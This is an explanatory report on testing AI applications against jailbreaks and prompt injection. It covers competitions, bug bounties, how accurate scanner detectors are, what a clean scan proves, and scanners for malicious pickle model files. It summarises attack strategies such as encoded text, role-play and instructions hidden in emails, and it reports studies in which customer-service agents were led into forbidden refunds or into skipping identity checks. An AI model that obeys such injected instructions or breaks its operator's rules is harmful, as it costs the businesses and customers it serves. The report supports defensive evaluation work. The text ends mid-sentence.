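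Most of the participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should. A typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and the result was often posted on social media as a screenshot. Nobody can build a reliable probe from a screenshot that leaves out half of the conversation or the model version. A bounty programme that requires a reproducible report, or a competition platform that saves every message, fixes much of this problem.

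The amateurs also influenced the professionals. One participant from a professional red team said that the team's academic framework had been of little use once the output was text instead of a number. The team started over and built new tools the way people on Twitter were.

The paper sorts the attacks into 12 strategies, which it divides into 35 more specific techniques:

| Category | Strategies |
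|---|---|
| Language | Using code or encoded text; prompt injection; changing the style of a request |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; indirect questions that bring out bias |
| Possible worlds | Imitating a computer system; inventing a world with different rules |
| Fiction | Changing the genre; redirecting a story; role-play |
| Stratagems | Trying again and again; asking the model to help with the attack |

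The participants saw some attacks stop working from one week to the next, and the researchers found that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. The table is therefore a useful check on a probe library. If the shop found that every jailbreak in its scan used encoded text, it would know it had tried only one of the 12 strategies. But the researchers do not claim their list is complete. It classifies how people word an attack, so it would not show the shop that it should test courier notices as well as emails.

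### What the public competitions found

In a competition, many outsiders attack the same targets, and the organizers record what they try. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. That is enough time for a beginner to discover that a model can fail, but it leaves little time for the slower attacks a determined fraudster might try.

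HackAPrompt, an online competition from the same year, set a narrower task in which contestants almost always had to make a model print one fixed English phrase. Each of the ten levels added different obstacles, such as filters on the input. The organisers, Schulhoff and colleagues, collected and published more than 600,000 prompts. A keyword detector can easily find a fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues question whether this goal influenced the contestants' strategies, and it probably did. A prompt that makes a model print a phrase may fail completely to make it issue a refund.

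The later competitions were closer to the shop's problem because the models had tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models, some not yet released, either in the chat or by indirect injection. The tools were simulated. The organisers hid the models' names, so contestants could not choose a target by its reputation. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

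Even with the models' names hidden, the comparison between them was not entirely fair. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after contestants had had time to practise on the other models, so it may have faced better attacks. The organisers warn that joining late may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition that concentrated on hidden instructions. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models and tried to cause 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. They could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, the results were:

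| Stage | Total | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the chat | 271,588 | 585 |
| Submissions for judging | 67,634 | 146 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | 19 |

About 13 per cent of the submissions succeeded, but participants saw the reply before submitting, so they could hold back obvious failures. The successes come to about 3 per cent of the attempts in the chat, a figure that misses any successful attacks that nobody submitted. Neither percentage is the chance that a courier notice would fool the shop's assistant. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so a customer using the same model with reasoning might get different results.

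To turn a competition's successful attack into a probe, a library would have to recreate the setting in which the attack worked. For an instruction hidden in an email, that means the particular mailbox, set of tools and user request. A library can also use data from human attacks less directly, to train an attacker model such as garak's.

### Do more testers find more flaws?

Open-source programmers often claim that if enough people look at a program, somebody will find each of its bugs. This works best when the number of bugs is limited and each repair removes one. An attack on a language model can be reworded endlessly and still work, so testers can keep reporting successes for years without coming close to finding them all.

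Outside testers also find the same flaws as one another. Under its rules as of July 2025, 0DIN paid the first person to report a low-severity flaw the full bounty, the second person half and the third a fifth, while anyone later only shared the credit. At the current rate of $500, three people who reported the same flaw would get $500, $250 and $100. For more serious flaws, everyone who reported within seven days of the first submission split the bounty. Rules this detailed suggest that duplicates are common. A duplicate adds nothing to the library, but the developer can infer from it that the flaw is easy to find, so a criminal might find it too.

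Findings that are not duplicates can still be very similar. 0DIN's incomplete index lists 31 public findings, and 11 of their titles mention chemistry, laboratories or forensics. One likely reason is that 0DIN scores jailbreaks with tests for content about drugs, chemical and biological weapons, gene editing and copyrighted books, so testers aim at those subjects. The reports may also have been more varied, and 0DIN happened to publish these. All but one of the findings are about what a model can be made to say. The exception, a leak of data from Mistral's assistant Le Chat through instructions in an email, is the only one that closely resembles the shop's courier notice.

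Prizes can narrow the search further. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful prompt for a challenge won $200, and a rival could take the prize with a shorter one. A real attacker has little reason to care about length. The rule encouraged contestants to keep working on challenges that somebody had already solved. Some may have found new methods that way, but others probably just removed words. The contest also paid $8,000 for first place and $250 for seventh, which gave skilled people a good reason to work hard and beginners almost none.

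A few persistent people may matter more than the size of the crowd. Mike Takahashi, who leads 0DIN's table of contributors, has 156 submissions, while the person in fifth place has 43. Two such people working for a week might help the shop more than a thousand visitors for an hour each. Settling the question would require giving a crowd and a small expert team the same target and the same total hours, then counting the different kinds of flaw each found.

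Outside testers are likely to miss attacks in languages other than English. Inie and colleagues note that most attack prompts are in English, and HackAPrompt's target phrase was English too. 0DIN accepts testers from anywhere in the world, but a tester in Warsaw may still write in English if that is the quickest way to a bounty. If the shop serves Polish customers, it can have garak translate its probes. This will show whether English attacks still work in Polish, but it won't find attacks that depend on Polish grammar or slang.

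The value of this work depends heavily on whether developers act on it. Mozilla writes that its six bounty techniques worked on real systems "before we closed the loop", which suggests that developers have dealt with them. But 0DIN's page about Eddings's finding gives no repair date or later test scores. Google, Anthropic and xAI may have fixed the flaw, replaced the models for other reasons, or decided that a low-severity copyright problem could wait. The competitions reach developers more directly, since some of the companies whose models were attacked were also sponsors. Sponsorship gives those companies access to the results and an incentive to read them, but it doesn't prove that they changed anything.

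The public probe at least lets outsiders check for themselves. If Eddings's attack fails on a current model, the developer may have fixed the weakness or only trained the model to refuse the published prompts. A tester would have to write new versions of the attack to find out which.

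## How far can a scanner's score be trusted?

A scanner's score can be wrong by tens of percentage points because detectors often misjudge whether an attack worked. In one test of garak, swapping the detector reversed most of the verdicts for six kinds of attack, although attacks and replies stayed the same.

A detector can count a failed attack as a success, which is a false alarm, or it can miss a successful one. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failed. For the online shop, a false alarm wastes an afternoon on a flaw that does not exist. A missed success is worse, because the fraudster's method keeps working and nobody at the shop knows.

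### Why keyword rules misfire

One of garak's keyword detectors counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase typical of refusals. The phrases come from ChatGPT conversations that were also used to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot, so the detector recognises the way one company's model used to refuse. If the shop's assistant turns down a £200 claim by writing that it will pass the email to a colleague, and no phrase on the list matches, the detector reports a breach. If the assistant instead writes "I'm sorry your parcel was late" and then wrongly pays the £200, a detector whose list includes "I'm sorry" would count the reply as a refusal and miss the breach.

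Other rules look for a sign that the attack worked. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which garak missed a jailbreak because the model wrote the name of its new persona without the colon that the rule required. In another example, Giskard's rule counted the word "unethical" as evidence of a refusal, although it appeared in a statement that the model was willing to produce unethical content.

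These rules are crude, but they always produce the same result for the same reply, and anyone can read the rule to see why a reply failed.

### Why judging models misfire differently

A judging model can handle unexpected wording but tends to misapply its instructions. In one of the PyRIT examples that Brokman and colleagues collected, the model under attack gave two answers to the same question, one refusing and one complying. The judging model identified the harmful information in the second answer but treated any refusal as proof that the attack had failed.

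In one Giskard example, one model wrote requirements for a good answer and another checked the reply against them. The first model added a requirement that the assistant give users a way to report problems, although the tester's description had said that the assistant worked without any outside mechanism. The second model then wrongly marked a plain refusal to help hack a school's computers as a failure.

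PyRIT and Giskard have the judge explain its verdict, so testers can find mistakes like these by reading the explanations. CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code, had no such feature. It cleared a reply that supplied code for hiding an attacker's server, and the researchers could not find out why.

The score also depends heavily on what the judge checks. One of garak's judging detectors looks for harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal, while another only checks whether the model refused. If a model agrees to write malware and then produces nonsense, the first should record a failed attack and the second a successful one.

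For this reason, researchers have overstated how well jailbreaks work. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that the scoring methods then in use rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human readers did, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers worse. The paper's own scoring method therefore measured how useful an answer was to someone with a forbidden request. The models have changed since then, but a scan that counts every non-refusal as a breach still has this problem. It matters less for the shop's refund probe, because the assistant either paid the money or did not.

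### Four scanners compared in 2024

Brokman and colleagues, all at Fujitsu, ran four scanners against four models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The scanners sent about 5,000 different prompts. The researchers then labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand to estimate each detector's margin of error.

| Scanner | Kind of attack | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
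|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
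| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the four models. Context and continuation attacks include attempts to draw out stereotypes. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes it fail.

The largest margin of error, 26.4 per cent, was for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R. According to the paper, it corresponds to a 37 per cent error rate in detecting successful attacks. The margin was larger than the 23 per cent success rate garak had reported for those attacks. For CyberSecEval's code tests, the margin was also larger than the reported result on all four models.

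The researchers concluded that PyRIT and Giskard, the scanners that use judging models, were the most reliable. That is plausible, but some of the supporting figures look odd. A margin of 0.1 per cent is hard to explain in a test with 20 prompts, where one wrong verdict is 5 per cent of the total. The smallest entries may be fractions printed as percentages. If so, 0.1 would mean 10 per cent, and PyRIT's multi-turn detector would be about as unreliable as garak's.

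The paper also says that garak's attacks were the highest quality because they had the highest success rates. Those rates came from garak's own detectors, which were among the least reliable in the study, so some of the reported successes may be false alarms.

These results are for versions from the second half of 2024, so they are not a reliable basis for ranking today's tools. The researchers' recommendation that regulators set a minimum accuracy for detectors is less dated. Under that rule, a scanner that could not recognise a certain kind of breach would not count as testing for it, however many attacks of that kind it sent.

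### The same replies with a different detector

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem in March 2026. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues) tested garak 0.13.2 with 25 categories of attack on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category in each scan, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies in total. They set the models to vary their replies as little as possible, so the second and third scans probably repeated much of the first, and the number of distinct replies is smaller.

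In the first of the study's two phases, garak's default detectors and Grok-4.1 each judged every reply. Grok-4.1 used a general set of instructions for recognising a successful attack. They disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The lowest rate of disagreement was 1.3 per cent.

To find out which detector was right when they disagreed, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the replies in the 22 categories in a second phase, without seeing the earlier verdicts. They gave it the probe's goal along with the prompt and the reply, and required it to work through several steps before deciding. Measured against its verdicts, which the researchers treated as correct, garak's default detectors were right 72 per cent of the time and Grok-4.1 was right 89 per cent of the time. The improvement comes from replacing the detectors with Grok.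 The paper attributes it to the verification method, but that step only measured the improvement.

| Attack category | Default detector correct | Grok-4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence (getting a model to drift off its task) | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Hidden instructions in documents | 89.3% | 91.3% |
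| Leaked training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The overall figures are unweighted averages of the category figures, and the first three rows account for about three-fifths of the difference between the two overall figures. In the other 19 categories, the default detectors average 81 per cent and Grok 88 per cent. In this test, therefore, a few of Garak's detectors were nearly useless and many were moderately good. In four categories, the default detector beat Grok.

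Random error can't explain the result for misleading claims. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, but the default detector was wrong 98 per cent of the time, so it and the two models were evidently measuring opposite things. garak has a detector for this kind of attack that counts the attack as a success whenever the reply fails to contradict a false claim. By default it reads only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while replies in the study could be up to 512 tokens long, so it could miss a correction near the end. If the study used this detector, that might explain some of the errors, but probably not such a high error rate. The cause could be a fault in the detector, or a difference between its definition of success and the one the researchers gave the models.

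Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 per cent in either direction, depending on the detector. They calculated this range by taking the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drawing a band of that width above and below Grok's score. They did not observe scores moving that far. The range is a worst case because it assumes that every disagreement pushes the score the same way, when in practice false alarms and misses partly cancel out. The 33 per cent also doesn't match the paper's own table, in which the two models disagreed on about 40 per cent of the replies on controversial topics. That figure would make the band wider.

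### Who checked the reference labels

The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 judging replies correctly. As a check, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and his labels matched the model's on 186, or 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 reported ten breaches that he rejected and missed four that he identified. Most of its false alarms involved encoded text or terminal control codes, where it tended to count a partial success as a complete one.

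This is reassuring about the average, but much less so about single categories, because the sample has only about eight replies for each of the 25 categories. One person did all the labelling, and he had helped design the method he was checking. A second reader who did not know the model's verdicts would have shown how often people disagree about what counts as a breach.

Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make the same mistakes, since both are large language models, and each shared mistake makes Grok look more accurate and the keyword detectors less accurate. The paper could have settled this by reporting how often the default detectors agreed with the human labels on the same 200 replies. Even so, shared mistakes could hardly explain an accuracy of 2 per cent.

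The choice of scanner also limits how widely the result applies. About 82 per cent of garak's built-in detectors used fixed rules, which is partly why the researchers chose it. A scanner that used models as judges would probably have shown less disagreement, though it might have made other errors.

### The price of a better detector

Erez and colleagues also calculated that replacing all of garak's detectors with Grok would add $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the few worst detectors raised average accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent for an extra 15 cents, and replacing the next group raised it to almost 89 per cent for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent with 17 replacements, then fell slightly as Grok replaced fixed rules that worked better in their categories.

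Using several judges did not improve accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok vote on each reply, and the majority was right 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvoted it.

The most relevant category for the shop is hidden instructions, because the courier notice is an attack of this kind. Grok improved accuracy in this category by only two points, and because the prompts are long, they made up almost half of the text Grok had to read. The shop could keep garak's default detector for these prompts and spend the money saved on a detector that checks the payment records.

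### Correcting the rate

If somebody has measured a detector's sensitivity and specificity, the tester can correct the attack success rate for its errors. The observed rate has two parts. One is the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, which gives the real successes that the detector caught. The other is the share of failed attacks multiplied by (1 − specificity), which gives the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives:

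true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose two detectors each flag 300 of 1,000 attacks as successful. The sensitivities and specificities here are hypothetical.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
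| Observed rate | 30% | 30% |
| Real successes caught | 238 | 127 |
| False alarms | 62 | 173 |
| Real successes missed | 140 | 7 |
| True rate | about 38% | about 13% |

If the shop tested one assistant with detector A and another with detector B, the two would look equally secure, even though attacks on the first succeed almost three times as often. Detector B catches nearly every successful attack, but it also flags one in five failed attacks as successful. Because most attacks fail, these false alarms soon outnumber the real successes.

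The correction makes the result less precise. With 300 successes in 1,000 attacks, the 95 per cent interval for the observed rate runs from about 27 to 33 per cent. After the correction for detector A, it runs from about 33 to 43 per cent, assuming the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Normally they are estimates too, which adds further uncertainty. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If detector B reported a success rate of only 10 per cent, the estimated true rate would be minus 13 per cent, because a detector with that specificity should report more than 10 per cent even if no attack succeeded. Either the specificity is wrong for this application or chance has distorted the sample.

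This calculation requires both of the detector's error rates, preferably for the same kind of attack and the same application. Accuracy figures like those in *When Scanners Lie* are not enough. If one attack in ten succeeds, a detector that marks every reply as safe is 90 per cent accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. The shop could get both error rates by reading a sample of its assistant's replies, but at a true success rate of 13 per cent, 200 random replies would contain only about 27 successes from which to estimate the sensitivity.

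The error rates can also change while the scanner stays the same. If the shop moves to a new model that refuses in different words, a keyword detector may report more breaches even though the assistant is no weaker. Month-to-month comparisons are therefore safest when the model's style hasn't changed. No correction can account for attacks missing from the library.

### What garak's maintainers have changed

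Garak's maintainers have since made detector errors easier to see, although they do not present their changes as a reply to Fujitsu. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they test detectors on replies that people or language models have already labelled. They measure precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. They then combine the two into an F1 score:

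F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 is rated excellent, and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is rated good. These ratings can mislead a tester whose attacks rarely succeed. On a benchmark with equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, detector B from the table would have an F1 of 0.88 (excellent) and detector A would have 0.73 (good). Yet in the example, detector B reported more than twice the true success rate. Garak also stores the recall for failed attacks (the specificity), so a tester can ignore the rating and put both recall figures into the formula.

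The maintainers have not tested every detector, and some of their labels come from language models, as in Fujitsu's study. They also warn that a detector that searches for one fixed marker may have a low F1 only because it was never designed for some of the replies. Users can still miss breaches in those replies, even if the detector works as designed.

Fujitsu tested version 0.13.2, which predates two other changes. According to AppSec Santa, version 0.14.1 added the confidence intervals, and version 0.15.0 added a refusal detector based on ModernBERT, a small model suited to classifying text. The new detector should depend less on exact phrases, and repeating Fujitsu's test on a current version would show how much it helps. A narrow confidence interval can still surround a badly wrong score if nobody has measured the detector's errors.

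Testers can also check a detector's results themselves. garak's *analyze* describes a tool that prints ten positive and ten negative examples from each probe on which the target did badly, for a person to read. Even a sample this small can expose a bad detector. One in five of the replies that detector A marked safe was really a breach, so ten of those replies would include at least one missed breach about 90% of the time.

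## Does passing a public probe library show that an application is secure?

No. A clean scan shows that the application withstood a list of published attacks on the day of the test. It is weak evidence that the application would withstand attacks invented later or designed specifically for it.

### What 100 failed attacks prove

Suppose the online shop sends its refund assistant 100 attacks, none succeeds, and the detector makes no mistakes. The true success rate may still be above zero, because 100 attempts can easily miss a rare failure. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which a tester would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no success in n attempts:

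(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 attempts, p is about 3 per cent. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as 3/n for a sample of n people, if n is more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove the drug harmless.

If each try has a 3 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. So the scan cannot rule out a flaw that an attacker would probably find with as many tries as the tester made.

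| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a breach in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. The last column also assumes that each try is independent, which is doubtful if the attacker repeats the same attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five malicious tasks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one try to 80 per cent with 25, according to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. If each try had an independent 57 per cent chance, success would have been almost certain within 25 tries, so some attacks evidently kept failing however often CAISI repeated them.

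The calculation in the table treats the probes as a random sample of the attacks that the assistant will face, but a public library is nothing like a random sample. Developers have had time to prepare for its attacks, nobody wrote them with this shop in mind, and a fraudster can choose an attack that isn't in the library. Running 10,000 probes from the same source would give the shop a very precise estimate of how often those probes succeed, but not of how often real attacks will.

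### Public attacks get old

Published attacks usually work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates fell overall as the models got newer. *SoK* (2026), a review that ran 13 attacks on ten models, found a similar but less even pattern. One attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against each of four older models, but 5 per cent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never against o1-mini. However, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time against Qwen3-235B, which is newer than both.

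Part of the improvement may come from developers training their models on the published prompts, which can raise scores without making a model more robust, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns. *SoK* checked whether newer models had been trained on HarmBench, the public dataset used in its tests, and concluded that this could not explain the whole improvement. However, developers could also have trained against the attack methods themselves.

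The filters that screen messages before they reach the main model have a similar problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, scored 91 per cent on the public prompts and 34 per cent on the new ones.

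Young suspects that the filters had learned from the public prompts, but the public and new sets aren't entirely comparable. Many of the new attacks posed as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise even if a filter has seen them before. The public set also included at least 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had ten. But even if Qwen3Guard handled every harmless prompt correctly, it must have caught more than 80 per cent of the public attacks, so the drop is still large.

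*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how a filter can get a good score without learning much about attacks. The researchers combined 18 datasets and measured how often a filter ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. It did so 99.6 per cent of the time when the training and test data came from the same datasets, but 91.2 per cent when the researchers kept one whole dataset out of the training. A filter can apparently learn what a collection looks like, for example that its attacks share a format. If the shop trained a filter on garak's probes and then scanned itself with garak, it could get an excellent result for this reason alone.

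Some public attacks stay useful for longer. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected attacks in a public challenge against a simulated email assistant, then replayed them on models that the challenge had not used. They succeeded 22 per cent of the time against GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, while the attacks in existing agent benchmarks had succeeded against the same model at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Passing one public collection therefore doesn't guarantee passing another. If the shop had relied on those benchmarks, it would have thought its email assistant almost immune.

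How much a pass shows also depends on which models the attacks were first used against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A library of attacks that defeated weak models is therefore a poor test of a robust one.

### Attackers adapt

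In 2025 and 2026, *The Attacker Moves Second*, CAISI and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that systems that resisted most fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted their methods to those systems.

A fixed library cannot reproduce this. If an engineer at the shop blocks each probe that succeeds, the next scan will be clean, but a fraudster who learns from the assistant's refusals may succeed as often as before.

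Adaptive tests need careful reading too. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack in which the attacking program never got enough feedback to improve. The paper says that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks. The shop should likewise report only which version of which library its assistant withstood, and when.

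### Every tool assumes a particular attacker

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that every red-teaming tool has a threat model built into it. A threat model describes the system, who might misuse it, what could go wrong and what harm would follow. CSET compares choosing a tool to a bank choosing equipment for people it hires to break into its vault. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors but not for testing whether a con artist could persuade an employee to open the vault, and they might even make the employee suspicious. If the bank is mainly worried about con artists, a failed attempt with lockpicks gives it false confidence.

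CSET surveyed 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. It describes garak as a ready-made benchmark for prompt injection and Inspect as a framework that testers supply with their own data and code. The description of garak is a little too narrow now that garak can write attacks during a test, but a team without programmers will probably still have to accept whatever threat model comes with the tool.

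For the shop, the likeliest attacker is a customer who wants money. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, studied almost exactly this case at IBM. They tested a simulated airline's customer-service agent, which had to follow rules about cancellations and refunds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something the rules prohibited. These are the results for GPT-4o:

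| Simulated customer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Used a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% |
| Asked without any special tactics | 42.5% |
| Made emotional appeals | 50.0% |
| Planned the conversation around the airline's rules | 70.0% |

The jailbreak did no better than simply asking. With only 20 scenarios, each run four times, the difference between those two rows may be chance, but the last row's lead is less likely to be. The models are old, and current ones may do better. Even so, a tester who used only the jailbreak would have reported half the rate that a customer who knew the rules could achieve.

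In a second set of tests, the agent worked for a shop and had to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. The attacks that took the rules into account bypassed this requirement in 6.7 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 46.7 per cent with Qwen2.5-70B. A rule this simple probably belongs in ordinary code, which a conversation can't change.

The researchers built the airline tests from an existing benchmark of customer requests. They ran an agent that ignored the rules, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. This gave them 20 usable tests from 50 requests. The shop could build probes for its £50 limit from old customer emails in the same way.

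### PyRIT and agents

A tool can also miss failures because of what it records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and OWASP's AI Exchange examined whether PyRIT could test agents. They connected PyRIT to GPT-4, already an old model in June 2026, and wrote scenarios in which an attacker tries to gain a more powerful role, plant false memories, change the agent's goal or misuse its tools.

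PyRIT was good at holding long hostile conversations, scoring the replies and logging everything so that testers could repeat an attack exactly. It was also easy to include in automatic checks of new code. But it could test only one target at a time, so it could not test attacks involving several agents. It also scored only the agent's text and could not observe which tools the agent called or what the agent stored in memory. The shop would therefore have to add its own check for refunds that the assistant pays without mentioning them.

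The evaluators rated PyRIT's coverage at 95 per cent or more for basic red-teaming tasks, 80 per cent for testing what an agent says and 40 per cent for testing what the whole system does. These figures are their own judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking is believable. The evaluators also found that PyRIT has no official, curated library of attacks, so users have to build their own datasets. A team's report that its application passed PyRIT therefore means very little unless the team says which attacks it sent.

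A small scan can easily give too much assurance, as one proposed test plan shows. It uses 20 prompts for each kind of attack and expects a well-protected model to fail less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the model fails on none of the 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 5 per cent would take at least 59 reasonably independent attempts with no failures.

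### What public probes are good for

A scan that finds a breach is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If someone confirms that a hidden instruction made a shop's AI application issue a refund, the shop knows the application has a flaw. Public probes can find such flaws with little effort.

In Help Net Security's *Scenario* (April 2026), Rogerio Chaves, chief technology officer of LangWatch, dismisses most red-teaming tools as "testing for yesterday's attacks". LangWatch makes a competing open tool, also called Scenario. Chaves is right that testing for old attacks is not enough, but the shop should at least withstand them because they are the easiest for a fraudster to copy.

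Public probes are also useful for retesting after an update. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and compared which of 91 attack templates worked best on each. Some pairs of models shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and differed only in the later safety training. The same template worked best on both models in 67 per cent of these pairs, compared with 27 per cent of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same text.

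So if the shop replaces its model, it should rerun the whole library, because repeating only the attacks that worked on the old model could miss the new one's weak points. The largest models in the study had one billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to those. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but the researchers labelled 1,200 replies by hand and still found that models from the same pretraining run were more alike.

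The study suggests that a shop that repeats the same probes every week might also notice if its provider replaced the model without saying so. The pattern of successes on just 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run from among 75 candidates 98 per cent of the time. The study did not test this on a commercial service, where system instructions and filters would also affect the pattern.

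Updates can make security worse. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between code that works and code that is also secure across versions of several families of code-writing models. When the researchers allowed 50 attempts, the gap in three families widened in the middle versions before narrowing again. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have hidden this. The study covers code that models write rather than attacks on applications, but it is a good reason to test after every update instead of once a year.

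An open test also lets other people check the test itself. When CAISI used AgentDojo, it fixed bugs in the standard scenarios, added tasks for stealing data, running malicious programs and sending phishing emails, and then published the changes. With a closed test, customers would have had to rely on the vendor to find those bugs.

### Does routine scanning reduce failures?

The evidence for these benefits comes from experiments on models and from how the tools work. None of it measures whether a deployed application failed less often after its owner began routine scans. CSET compares tool designs, the Cloud Security Alliance assesses features, and Help Net Security gives no results from Scenario's users. *SoK* lists extensive outside red teaming as one likely reason newer models resist attacks better, but this is only a hypothesis, and it concerns model developers rather than shops.

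Comparing attacks on companies that scan regularly with attacks on those that don't would be difficult, because companies that scan are probably more careful in other ways too, and many successful attacks go unnoticed. Researchers could instead randomly assign routine scans to some of a company's applications. After six months, testers who had not seen the scan results would attack both groups with new methods. If the scanned applications did better only against attacks in the library, the scans would have raised their scores without making them more secure.

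## What do open scanners find in the software around the model?

Open scanners can catch most malicious model files and agent skills, but usually only at settings that also flag many harmless ones. Results vary widely between tests. In four tests from 2026, the same skill scanner caught between 2.5 and 93 per cent of the malicious samples.

### Model files that run code

Suppose the online shop downloads a small model from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, to sort its email by language. Although a model is mostly numbers, many models come in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer follows these instructions as it loads the file, and they can import a function, call it or change existing objects. They normally put the model's parts together, but in a malicious file they can also run system commands and steal the shop's passwords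 before the model reads any email.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Scanners such as picklescan and ModelScan read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and check each imported function against a list. ModelScan mainly uses a blocklist of dangerous functions, so it can miss any that aren't listed. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags any import that isn't on it. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, combines the two methods.

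All three scanners classify a function mostly by its name, although harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a flagged function for routine rebuilding of the saved model.

The researchers then tested the scanners on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, along with DITTO, a scanner of their own:

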